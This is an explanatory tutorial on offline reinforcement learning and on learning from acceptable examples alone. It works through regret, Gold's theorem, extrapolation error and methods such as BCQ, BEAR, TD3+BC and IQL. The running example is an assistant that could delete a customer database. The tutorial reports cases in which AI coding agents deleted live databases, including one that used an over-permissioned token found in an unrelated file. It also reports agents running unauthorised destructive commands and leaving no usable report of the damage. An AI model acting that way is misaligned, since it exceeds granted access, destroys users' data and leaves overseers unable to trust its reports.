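# Learning what not to do from data that never shows it being done

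## What does it mean for a harm to be missing from the data?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act well from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without trying anything out itself. This appeals most where experiments are dangerous, as in medicine, driving, robotics and the running of computer systems. But people in these fields also try not to cause harm while collecting data, so the worst actions seldom appear in the dataset, and the program has no examples of where those actions lead. Developers who fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers face much the same problem.

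### A running example

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on logs of 10,000 sessions in which its administrators handled tickets by resetting passwords, freeing disk space and repairing reports. No one deletes the customer database in any of these sessions. The company then gives the assistant the administrators' credentials, which would let it delete the database with one command.

The example is realistic. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 in which AI agents deleted live databases. In the latest, a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential problem while working on a test system, found an access token with far too many permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data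 from its own copies.

A *state* is the situation in which the assistant has to decide what to do, including the open ticket, the contents of the disks and the available credentials. An *action* is something it can do there, such as running a command. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task, such as 10 for a resolved ticket. The *cost* is a separate number that measures harm, such as 1 when customer data are lost and 0 otherwise.

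Cost is kept separate from reward so that reward can't offset harm. If losing the database took 1,000 points off the reward, 101 resolved tickets would more than make up for it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a fixed threshold. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study the strict version, where the threshold is zero and no number of resolved tickets can make up for losing the database.

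The *behaviour policy* is whatever person or program chose the recorded actions, here the administrators and their scripts. The *support* is the set of state-action pairs that the process behind the data has a nonzero probability of producing. An *unseen action* is one that the dataset does not contain for the given situation; the usual term in papers is out-of-distribution. An unseen action can still lie within the support. If an administrator deletes the database by mistake in one session out of 50,000, a log of 10,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of containing no such mistake, and would then look the same as the log of a company where nobody would ever make it.

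A harm can be missing from the data even when the action that would cause it is common, because the harm depends on both the action and the state in which it is taken. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran DROP TABLE, the standard command for deleting a database table, on production systems. Both targets were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild, and no production data was lost. The company's 10,000 sessions could include hundreds of commands like these, but they include none that target the customer table.

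### Values, and actions that nobody took

Actions have delayed effects, so a learner needs more than the immediate reward. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards a little for each step of delay. Under the best possible policy, and with a predictable next state, the action value satisfies

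Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. Computing the right-hand side and using it as the new estimate of the left is a *Bellman backup*. It carries value back from later states to earlier ones.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an administrator is handling a ticket about a full disk. In state s, the administrator archives old log files, which takes some time, so the reward is −1. The disk now has room (state s′), and the record contains two possible next actions. Checking the result and closing the ticket earns a reward of 10, while closing it unchecked earns 4 because such tickets sometimes come back. Both actions end the session, so their action values equal their rewards. With γ = 0.9, the backup gives Q(s, archive) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

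But the maximum covers every action the assistant could take in s′, including deleting the customer database. No session in the log provides a value for that action. A neural network trained on the log will still output one, and if it is too high, the error carries over into the estimated value of archiving.

Imitation avoids this problem during training. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, much as a classifier learns to predict labels. It never needs a value for an action that is missing from the record. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on the recorded behaviour. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, gives the example of a support desk where one expert is good with angry customers and another is good with display drivers. A learner that estimates values could combine the first expert's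 friendly opening with the second's troubleshooting, and so handle a case that neither expert ever solved.

To find an improvement like that, the learner has to estimate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call these estimates counterfactual queries and treat them as central to the field's difficulty. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an offline learner cannot check a guess by trying it, as a learner with live access can. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states that without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences of actions wholly absent from the data.

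A clone of careful administrators isn't trained to delete the database, but it could still do so by mistake. A small error may take it to a state that no administrator ever faced, where its training doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Levine and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes in a session of H steps, for a clone that errs at a rate ε on states like those in the record. Up to a constant, the best available guarantee is H²ε. It would be Hε if an expert could also label the right action in the states that the clone itself reaches. For a session of 50 commands and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two figures are 2.5 and 0.05.

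### The same terms for language models

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model as a policy π(y|x) that produces an answer y to a prompt x. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The model can also be described one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in which case the action is the next token and the state is all the text so far. The behaviour policy is the people or other models that wrote the example answers.

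Two things change with language models. The first is the number of steps. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard set-up has only one step, because the response does not determine the next prompt and the reward goes to the response as a whole. An assistant that runs commands faces many steps again, because each command changes what the computer prints next. The second is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible strings of just 20 tokens. Nearly every response to nearly every prompt is therefore missing from the data, so being unseen can hardly count as a sign of danger by itself.

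Developers train these models in stages. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same kind of prediction on selected prompts with good answers, so the model learns by imitation. In *reward-model training*, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learns to score the preferred answer higher. *Preference training* then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Lambert observes that learning from preferences also shows a model what kinds of response to avoid. It does so only for answers that appear in the comparisons.

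Preference training normally includes a brake. The *reference model* is the model that this training starts from, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning, and the learner pays a charge for departing from it. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the charge. KL stands for *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

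KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a prompt about a full disk has two answers. The reference model gives "archive the logs" a probability of 0.9 and "delete the logs" 0.1, while the model in training gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. With β = 0.1, the *KL penalty* is about 0.05 points of reward. The divergence would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. It would be infinite if the reference model gave deletion zero probability and the model in training gave it any, which is why *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) considers only policies with the same support as the reference.

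### Three ways for a harm to be absent

In the simplest case, the harm never occurred, because the administrators knew better or somebody stepped in. Xue and colleagues describe robot data in which people halt the machine whenever it nears an obstacle. The recording stops before anything has gone wrong, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision a moment later. The equivalent in the company's logs is a clean-up script that will reach the customer database in ten minutes and that only a senior colleague has permission to stop. She stops it after two minutes, and the session goes into the log as harmless. Both are examples of an *infeasible state*, which breaks no rule yet but from which every course of action open to the learner will soon break one. Xue and colleagues object that existing methods treat all such data as equally safe.

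Harm can also be absent because somebody filtered it out. Perhaps an administrator deleted the database, and the data team removed that session before training. Deletion is then within the support of what administrators do but outside the support of the process that produced the dataset, and nobody could tell from the finished log that a session had been removed. Such filtering is common in pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and sensitive personal details among the material that the model's developers filtered out or redacted. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters only knowledge that could help with biological weapons. A blocklist flags suspect documents and a small classifier checks them, which uses less than 1% as much computation as training.

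The filter's effect depends on whether the harm lies in what a model knows or in what it does. A model that has read little about pathogens is less able to help an attacker. But the office assistant can still delete a table after the one disaster is removed from its data, because it learned how from the harmless examples. This fits the observation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

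Filters also miss some harmful content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says that most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove only a small amount of it, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty. The remaining case, then, is harm that occurred and stayed in the data without a label. Suppose that in one of the 10,000 sessions an administrator overwrote a week of orders, the ticket closed as resolved, and a colleague restored the orders the next day. The session still has its full 10 points in the log. For imitation, this is worse than having no example, because the model now has the mistake to copy.

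Real logs of coding agents can contain harms that nobody has labelled. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The sessions had no labels for failure, so the researchers used a language model to find moments where a developer objected, then a second pass to remove unsupported finds. This left 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Most made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage, but some involved destructive commands that nobody had authorised. The method misses failures that developers fixed without comment. Agents' own reports are no substitute for labels either. When Kaya and colleagues had small open-weight models work on test databases, at least one in five of the damaging trials produced no usable report of what had happened, usually because the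 model ran out of turns before writing one.

Academic benchmarks make the problem easier by scoring every recorded step for harm. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tries to use less information, relying on comparisons of which of two stretches of behaviour is safer and a yes-or-no safety verdict on each whole episode in a random sample. Even these labels require someone who can recognise the harm when they see it.

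### Where the missing information could come from

If the log does not contain the cost of deleting the database, something else has to supply it. There are four candidates.

One approach is a cautious default, where the assistant treats whatever the data do not cover as bad until there is reason to think otherwise. This requires no knowledge of databases, but it also treats a better backup tool as bad if no administrator happened to use it.

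The assistant can also infer what not to do from what people avoid. In every session about a full disk, the administrators could have deleted the customer database, which would have freed more space than anything they did. Skilled people who pass up such an easy solution hundreds of times probably have a reason. How much the assistant can conclude depends on how skilled the administrators were and whether they knew they could delete the database.

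Outside knowledge is the most obvious source of information about a harm missing from the data. The company may have a written rule against it, and harms that never happened there have happened elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated attacks disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including a deleted production database. Such cases may already be in a pretrained language model's training data. Xue and colleagues use outside knowledge by giving a language model a plain-language description of the safety rule and having it write the cost function.

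Finally, developers can add *negative examples*, training examples marked as what not to do. They might stage a deletion on a copy of the system, or write one out as text. Xue and colleagues simulate theirs. They learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, run the policy in it, and keep only the runs that end in a violation. Learned or generated models then produce both the simulated events and the judgment of whether they are violations, so an error in either ends up in the examples.

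## Can permitted examples alone show where the boundary lies?

Developers generally can't learn what is unacceptable from a record of acceptable behaviour alone, however long it is. If they could, it would save them a lot of work.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the company's assistant has to deal with a full disk. It can archive old files, which is worth 5, or run a clean-up command that no administrator ever ran. In world A the command is harmless and quicker than archiving, so it is worth 10. In world B it also wipes the customer database and is worth −1,000. Each value combines reward and penalty in a single number to keep the arithmetic short. The administrators behave the same way in both worlds, so both worlds produce the same logs of their actions with the same probabilities.

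A learning algorithm is a function from a dataset to a policy, so the same dataset gives the same policy, whether the algorithm fills in a small table or trains a huge neural network. The assistant will therefore treat the command identically in both worlds, although the right choice differs between them. Ten million more sessions wouldn't help, because those sessions would also be the same in both worlds.

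It still has to choose. Let p be the probability that it tries the command, and let *regret* be the gap between what the better option earns and what the assistant earns on average. In world A it loses 5 whenever it archives, so its regret is 5(1 − p). In world B it loses 1,005 whenever it runs the command, so its regret is 1,005p. Raising p lowers one and raises the other, which means that the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

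5(1 − p) = 1,005p, so p = 5/1,010, or about 0.5%.

The worst-case regret is then about 4.98, hardly better than the 5 that the assistant risks by never trying the command. A designer who cares about the lowest possible payoff would set p to zero, since archiving earns 5 in either world. A designer who assigns world B a probability q would run the command only if 10(1 − q) − 1,000q exceeds 5, which again requires q to be below 5/1,010. But that designer can't get q from the log, because the log is equally likely in both worlds and so leaves q unchanged.

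These answers are cautious because of the payoffs. If the command were worth −5 in world B, the regret rule would try it a third of the time, given the same log. This caution is a rule for deciding under ignorance, and an assistant learns nothing about the command by following it.

### Gold's theorem

This argument assumes that the harmless command of world A never appears in the record. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied language learning in a more generous setting, where everything permitted eventually appears. A *language* in this theory is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the commands that are safe to run. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It sees the strings of the true language one by one, in any order, and names a candidate after each string. It never sees a string marked as incorrect and gets no feedback on its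 guesses. It *identifies the language in the limit* if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

A learner can easily find the boundary from permitted examples alone when there are only two candidates. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a language that contains either all strings or only those of even length. The learner guesses "even" until it sees a string of odd length, then switches permanently to "all". Its guess is eventually right in either case, although no fixed number of examples is enough to make it certain.

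Gold proved that with infinitely many candidates, even very simple ones, there may be no learner that succeeds. Number the possible commands 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are safe or all but one are. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses sets of this kind, the integers with one left out, to show how an adversary can defeat a learner. The adversary shows the commands in order but skips command 1. If the learner never guesses "all except 1", the adversary never shows command 1, and the learner fails in a world where that command is unsafe. If the learner does make that guess, the adversary shows command 1 and starts skipping the lowest-numbered command it has not yet shown, until the learner guesses that this one is the exception. Then it shows that command too and repeats the process. If this goes on forever, every command eventually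 appears, so all of them are safe, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Any finite set of examples that fits "all safe" also fits "all safe except one", where the exception is a command not yet seen. In 1980, Dana Angluin gave the exact condition for learning from permitted examples alone. Every candidate must have a finite *tell-tale* set of its own commands that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. "All safe" has no such set, because any finite set leaves out some command that could be the exception.

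A cautious learner does better here than a permissive one. Suppose the cautious learner always guesses that the lowest-numbered command it hasn't seen is the unsafe one. If command 7 is unsafe, commands 1 to 6 will all appear eventually, and from then on the guess is right. The learner therefore succeeds in every world that contains an unsafe command. It fails only in the world where all commands are safe, because there it keeps naming harmless commands. A permissive learner, which always guesses "all safe", succeeds only in that world.

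*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several common misreadings of the theorem by psychologists and philosophers. The theorem applies to every learner, including those with built-in preferences or poor memories, though some have claimed that it covers only unbiased learners with unlimited memory. Learnability depends on how the candidate languages nest inside one another, and not, as others have claimed, on whether a single language is too complex to learn. A learner with only one candidate can just name it, and even an infinite family is trivial to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence. A learner can therefore succeed if somebody rules out enough candidates beforehand, but that takes knowledge from outside the examples.

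### Valid answers without the boundary

An assistant may not need to know every safe command, as long as the ones it uses are safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study this easier task. After each example, the learner tries to produce a new string from the true language, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

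Their simplest example uses evenly spaced sequences of integers, some with a starting point and some infinite in both directions. No learner can identify the true sequence in every case. But once a learner has seen 4 and 10, it can infer that 16, 22 and 28 also belong, because every candidate sequence that contains 4 and 10 contains them too.

In harder families, no unseen string belongs to every remaining candidate. The numbered commands are such a family, since each unseen command is unsafe in some possible world. The general algorithm gets around this by favouring small candidates:

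1. At step t, take the first t candidates and drop any that lacks a string already seen.
2. Mark a candidate as *critical* if it lies inside every surviving candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Produce an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

Each critical candidate is contained in the one before it. The true language becomes critical after finitely many steps and remains critical. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every string in it is valid. The learner never finds out which candidate is the true language.

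The algorithm may, however, end up using only a small part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that this narrowing is unavoidable for most families of languages when the generator belongs to a large class of language models, including those that predict one token at a time. If such a model is trained on valid strings alone, it can't learn to cover the whole language without also producing invalid strings.

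When mistakes can cause harm, a more serious problem is that the guarantee allows any finite number of them before the learner stops making them. For the numbered commands, a learner could always propose the number just above the highest one it has seen. If command 7 is unsafe, it will propose 7 only while 6 is the highest number shown, and it will make no mistakes after that. But if the assistant runs what it proposes, one such mistake is enough to lose the database. The learner may also need an extremely large number of examples before its mistakes stop. *Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some simple families this number exceeds any computable bound.

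Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, loosen the requirement further by letting the learner make mistakes forever, as long as mistakes make up no more than a set fraction of the steps in the long run. Some uncountable families become learnable under this weaker requirement. But even a long-run rate of zero allows infinitely many mistakes, which may be tolerable if the mistakes are wrong dates in an essay but not if they are deleted databases.

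### Checking somebody else's answers

A separate detector might catch the bad answers. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when this is possible for *hallucinations*, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. Let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements that the model can produce. The detector sees examples from K and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must decide whether all of G lies inside K, and from some point on its answer must always be correct.

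They prove that a detector exists for a countable family of candidates exactly when a learner can identify the true language in that family. To prove one direction, they build a detector from an identifier. The identifier eventually settles on K, and the detector then checks all possible statements one at a time for one that is in G but not in K.

The other half builds an identifier out of a detector. At step t, the identifier takes the first t candidates, discards those that lack an example already seen, and passes each of the rest to the detector as if it were a language model's output. It then names the first candidate that the detector clears. Among the candidates before K, the examples eventually rule out those that lack some true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain all the true statements and some false ones, so the identifier eventually names K. Detection from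 correct examples alone is therefore as hard as identification, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible for most families.

With labelled negative examples, detection is possible for every countable family. The detector receives every possible statement in some order, each labelled true or false, and looks for a false one that the model can produce. If there is one, the detector finds it after finitely many steps. Kalavasis and colleagues similarly find that negative examples make it possible to generate the whole language without errors.

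This result needs every false statement to appear with its label eventually, and no company could supply that. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a learner with less complete information. It sees strings from a true language and from a harmful one, and the safe strings are those in the true language but not the harmful one. A string can appear first as valid and only later as harmful, much as an administrator might use a command for months before a security review bans it. Some strings outside the safe set may also never appear with a harmful label. They prove that even with these harmful examples, identifying the safe set is still impossible in general, and generating from it is at least as hard as ordinary identification.

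These theorems assume that there are no prompts, every statement is clearly true or false, the training data contain no errors, and the learner has unlimited computing power. As Karbasi and colleagues argue, these simplifications strengthen the impossibility results, because a real detector has a harder task. They do not strengthen the positive results, which guarantee success only in the limit. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

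The theorems demand success in every possible world, but a learner that fails in some of them may still do well in the one it is actually in. The theorems also leave out how often each string appears. Drawing the examples at random does not by itself change the outcome, according to Karbasi and colleagues. In their main setting, Kalavasis and colleagues draw examples at random and require success for every distribution that gives each valid string some chance of appearing, however small. A valid string can then be so rare that its absence from a million examples is almost no evidence that it is invalid.

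### When absence counts as evidence

A learner can infer more about the boundary if it assumes something about how people chose the examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum considers a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a player has to work out which ones from a few examples. Suppose the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30. They fit "multiples of ten", which covers 10 numbers, and also "multiples of five", which covers 20. If the examples are random draws from the accepted numbers, their probability is (1/10)⁴ under the narrow rule and (1/20)⁴ under the broad one, so the narrow rule makes them 16 times as likely. If these are the only possible rules and were equally plausible at the start, the narrow rule now has a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, and the chance that the program accepts 35 has dropped from 50% to about 6%.

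Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain an advantage over larger ones that grows exponentially with the number of examples. After a single example, the ratio in this case is only 2 to 1. The eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment followed roughly this pattern. After one example, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After these four, they rated nearly every multiple of ten close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0. A model built on the principle accounted for 91% of the variation in their ratings. A version based only on whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, and not on its size, accounted for 74%. Under that version, the two rules would stay equally likely no matter how many multiples of ten appeared.

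The same reasoning can distinguish the two worlds because it drops the premise that they produce the same record. Suppose that ten ways of freeing disk space are safe in both worlds, that the untried command is an eleventh in world A, and that administrators choose evenly among the safe options. The chance that 50 sessions pass without the command is (10/11)⁵⁰, or about 0.9%, in world A and 100% in world B, so the log is about 117 times as likely in world B. An assistant that initially gave world B a probability of 0.1% would have run the command, because that is below the cutoff of about 0.5%. After the 50 sessions, that probability rises to about 10.5%, and the assistant should not run the command.

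All of this depends on how often we assume the administrators use the command. Perhaps few of them know about it, and in world A they would use it in only one session in 50,000. Then 10,000 sessions without it are only 1.2 times as likely in world B as in world A. The assistant's probability for world B rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, so it runs the command. If the data team removed every session in which anyone used the command, the log is equally likely in both worlds, and the command's absence is no evidence for either.

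## Why do learners overrate untried actions, and does keeping to the data fix it?

The log can't show what an untried command is worth, but a value learner still assigns it a value. The Bellman backup then uses the highest estimate among the available commands, which is usually too high. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*, in which the learner gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from its data.

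### How the error gets in and spreads

Training moves the network's values for recorded actions towards the results in the log. It doesn't correct the values of unseen actions, which depend on how the network generalises and may be too high or too low. The learner then takes the highest estimate, which favours actions whose values are too high.

Suppose the log covers one action well in some state, and the learner correctly values it at 1. Nine other actions are unseen. Each is worth 0, and the network's estimates for them vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the nine averages about 1.5 and has a 79% chance of exceeding 1. When it does, the learner picks an unseen action over the good one. The estimated value of the action it picks averages about 1.55, while the true value averages 0.21.

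Suppose one of the nine actions deletes the customer database. The log contains no deletions to lower its estimate, so the estimate varies around 0 like those of the other eight. The learner would choose deletion about 9% of the time.

The backup also carries the inflated number to earlier states. If a recorded action leads to this state and earns nothing on the way, its value should be 0.9 with γ = 0.9, but the learner sets it to about 1.4, so a recorded action is now overrated too. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bounds the growth of these errors. After each round of backups, an action's error is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the previous round's largest error at the next state. If every round adds 0.55 and γ is 0.99, the total can approach 0.55/(1 − 0.99) = 55. A neural network can make the errors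 worse, because raising the value of one action often raises the values of similar ones, which then enter the next backup.

The errors can be systematic. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a world with two states and two actions, in which action A earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The best behaviour is to alternate between A and B, so a record of it contains A only in the first state. A learner that estimates values from similar cases has a single example of each action and applies it in both states. With γ = 0.9, it values A at about 5.3 and B at about 4.7, so it always chooses A, even in the second state. Similarly, a learner whose log contains hundreds of harmless DROP TABLE commands on scratch tables could rate the command highly for the customer table.

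A learner with live access makes the same overestimates, but it then tries the overrated action, gets 0 and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimating can be useful here, since it leads the learner to explore what it knows least about. With a fixed dataset, the learner never tries the action, so the estimate stays high. But live access wouldn't solve the problem of the customer database, because the learner would have to delete it once to learn that it shouldn't.

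Extrapolation error can also affect actions that are in the data. If an action's outcome is partly random, a few recorded examples may give the wrong odds. Training also puts most weight on common situations, so value estimates for rare recorded actions can be poor.

### What the experiments found

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm for tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. One agent collected data by controlling the robot, and a newly initialised offline agent learned from those data without ever controlling it. They compared three kinds of dataset:

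- *Final buffer*: everything a collecting agent did during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied.
- *Concurrent*: both agents trained at the same time on the same growing record, which the collecting agent produced with a little noise.
- *Imitation*: a million steps from a fully trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the collecting agent on all three datasets. The concurrent result is the most surprising because the two agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, yet the offline agent fell far behind in every trial. On the expert data, the offline agent soon switched to actions the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

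Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't stop learners from overrating untried actions. Kumar and colleagues trained a learner on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its estimated values were enormous while its actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. The problem extends beyond continuous actions to Atari games, where the player has a short list of possible moves. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods did worse on these games than the policy that had collected the data.

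But unrestricted learners often did well when the data came from a policy that acted at random, which leaves few actions untried. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure on near-optimal data to its lack of mistakes. This is a problem for the company, because careful administrators produce the kind of log on which an unrestricted learner does worst.

### Choosing only among recorded actions

The simplest remedy is to exclude unseen actions from the maximum. The basic form of Fujimoto and colleagues' *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) does this by considering only actions that the dataset contains for the next state. In the full-disk example, those actions are checking the result and closing the ticket unchecked, so deletion is excluded and archiving keeps its correct value of 8.

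Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, as long as every action has a fixed outcome and the data consist of whole sessions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The fixed-outcome condition matters for safety because a command that wipes the disk one time in twenty looks harmless in a log with one successful run, and that one run is enough for the method to allow the command.

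Continuous actions almost never recur exactly, so a learner can't check them against a list of actions in the data. The full version of BCQ instead trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data. It draws ten proposals, uses another network to adjust each one within a narrow range, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to imitation if it draws one proposal and makes no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

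Fujimoto and colleagues added a harder dataset of 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest of the time. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on all four kinds of data, although plain imitation did best on the pure expert data. When they let BCQ adjust actions over a wider range on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became unstable.

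They also tried to detect unfamiliar actions directly. They trained four or ten value networks and had the policy choose actions for which the networks' estimates differed least. This steadied the estimates, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

### Matching the support or matching the frequencies

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to what the behaviour policy usually did. A policy can stay close to the data in two ways, which give very different results when most of the data are mediocre.

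Suppose that administrators who have freed some disk space check the result in 10% of sessions and close the ticket unchecked in the other 90%. The reward is 10 for checking and 4 for not checking, so the administrators average 4.6, as does a policy that imitates them. *Frequency matching* keeps the probability of each action close to its share of the data. If the rule allows a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the administrators' behaviour, the policy can check in about 26% of sessions and average 5.5. *Support matching* only requires that the policy choose actions with some probability in the data, so the policy can check every time and average 10. Both rules exclude deleting the database, which no administrator ever does, so frequency matching gives up 4.5 points here without adding any protection against unseen actions.

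Kumar and colleagues built their method, BEAR, around support matching. In theory, the learned policy may choose only actions that the behaviour policy takes with a probability of at least ε. They bound the expected gap in value between the learned policy and the best one. In simplified form, the bound is

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α]

Here δ is the largest error a single backup adds, and α measures the loss from ruling out the best policy. C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and can be infinite if they leave the data's support. Lowering ε permits more policies, which reduces α but increases C. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound is more useful for showing this trade-off than for predicting how well a policy will do.

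The behaviour policy's exact probabilities are unknown, so in practice BEAR compares a few actions from the learned policy with a few from the data, using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how different two sets of samples are. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, this measure responded mostly to differences in support when the samples were small. On a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ and an unrestricted learner by large margins, while BCQ often did about as well as simple imitation. BEAR also learned well from random and near-optimal data.

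A broader comparison did not find that support matching explained BEAR's results. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested several distance measures on four simulated robots with five datasets each, tuning the settings for every variant. KL divergence, which compares frequencies, did as well as BEAR's measure, and two measures designed for support matching brought no clear benefit. With the recommended settings, the learned policy almost never stayed within BEAR's limit, so the limit worked more like a heavy penalty than a rule.

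Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in these datasets led the robots into many different states, but didn't make them try many different actions in any one state. If so, support matching and frequency matching would permit much the same policies. They expect the difference to matter more in problems with few states or a single decision, and the ticket example is one of these. *BRAC+* (2021) reports a more direct failure of BEAR's measure. On datasets that mixed an expert with a mediocre policy, the measure barely penalised unseen actions, and the learned policies were no better than clones. The argument for support matching still holds in the ticket example, but BEAR's way of measuring support is unreliable.

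### Adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took a simpler approach. They started from TD3, an improved relative of DDPG, and added behaviour cloning to its objective. The resulting method, *TD3+BC*, looks for the policy that maximises the average over the dataset of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the action that the policy chooses and a is the recorded one. The first term rewards a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the record. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the value estimates, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Apart from rescaling the inputs, this is the only change to TD3.

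Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets for simulated tasks. Over 15 datasets, it scored a total of 979, against 595 for cloning and 975 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It trained in 39 minutes, while the earlier method took more than two hours. When they removed the imitation term, the method did well only on some of the random datasets.

The imitation term penalises squared distance from recorded actions, so it can favour an action that nobody took. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset swerve left around an obstacle (action −1) and half swerve right (action +1). A policy that drives straight ahead (action 0) is 1 away from every recorded action, so its average penalty is 1. A policy that always swerves left has a penalty of 0 on half the data and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. The imitation term therefore favours driving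 into the obstacle. Only the value term could prevent this, but the data contains no collisions to train it on.

### Learning without evaluating unseen actions

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC all still compute values for actions that the learned policy proposes, and some of these may lie outside the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this entirely. Their method, *implicit Q-learning* or IQL, evaluates only recorded actions during training. Alongside the action values it learns a state value V(s), which stands in for the maximum. It trains V(s) with the *expectile loss*

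L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore has weight τ when a recorded action's value is above V(s) and weight 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, so V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ moves V(s) towards the highest of those values. For the administrators who check 10% of the time, V is 4.6 with τ = 0.5, 7 with τ = 0.9 and 9.5 with τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the highest value within the support as τ approaches 1.

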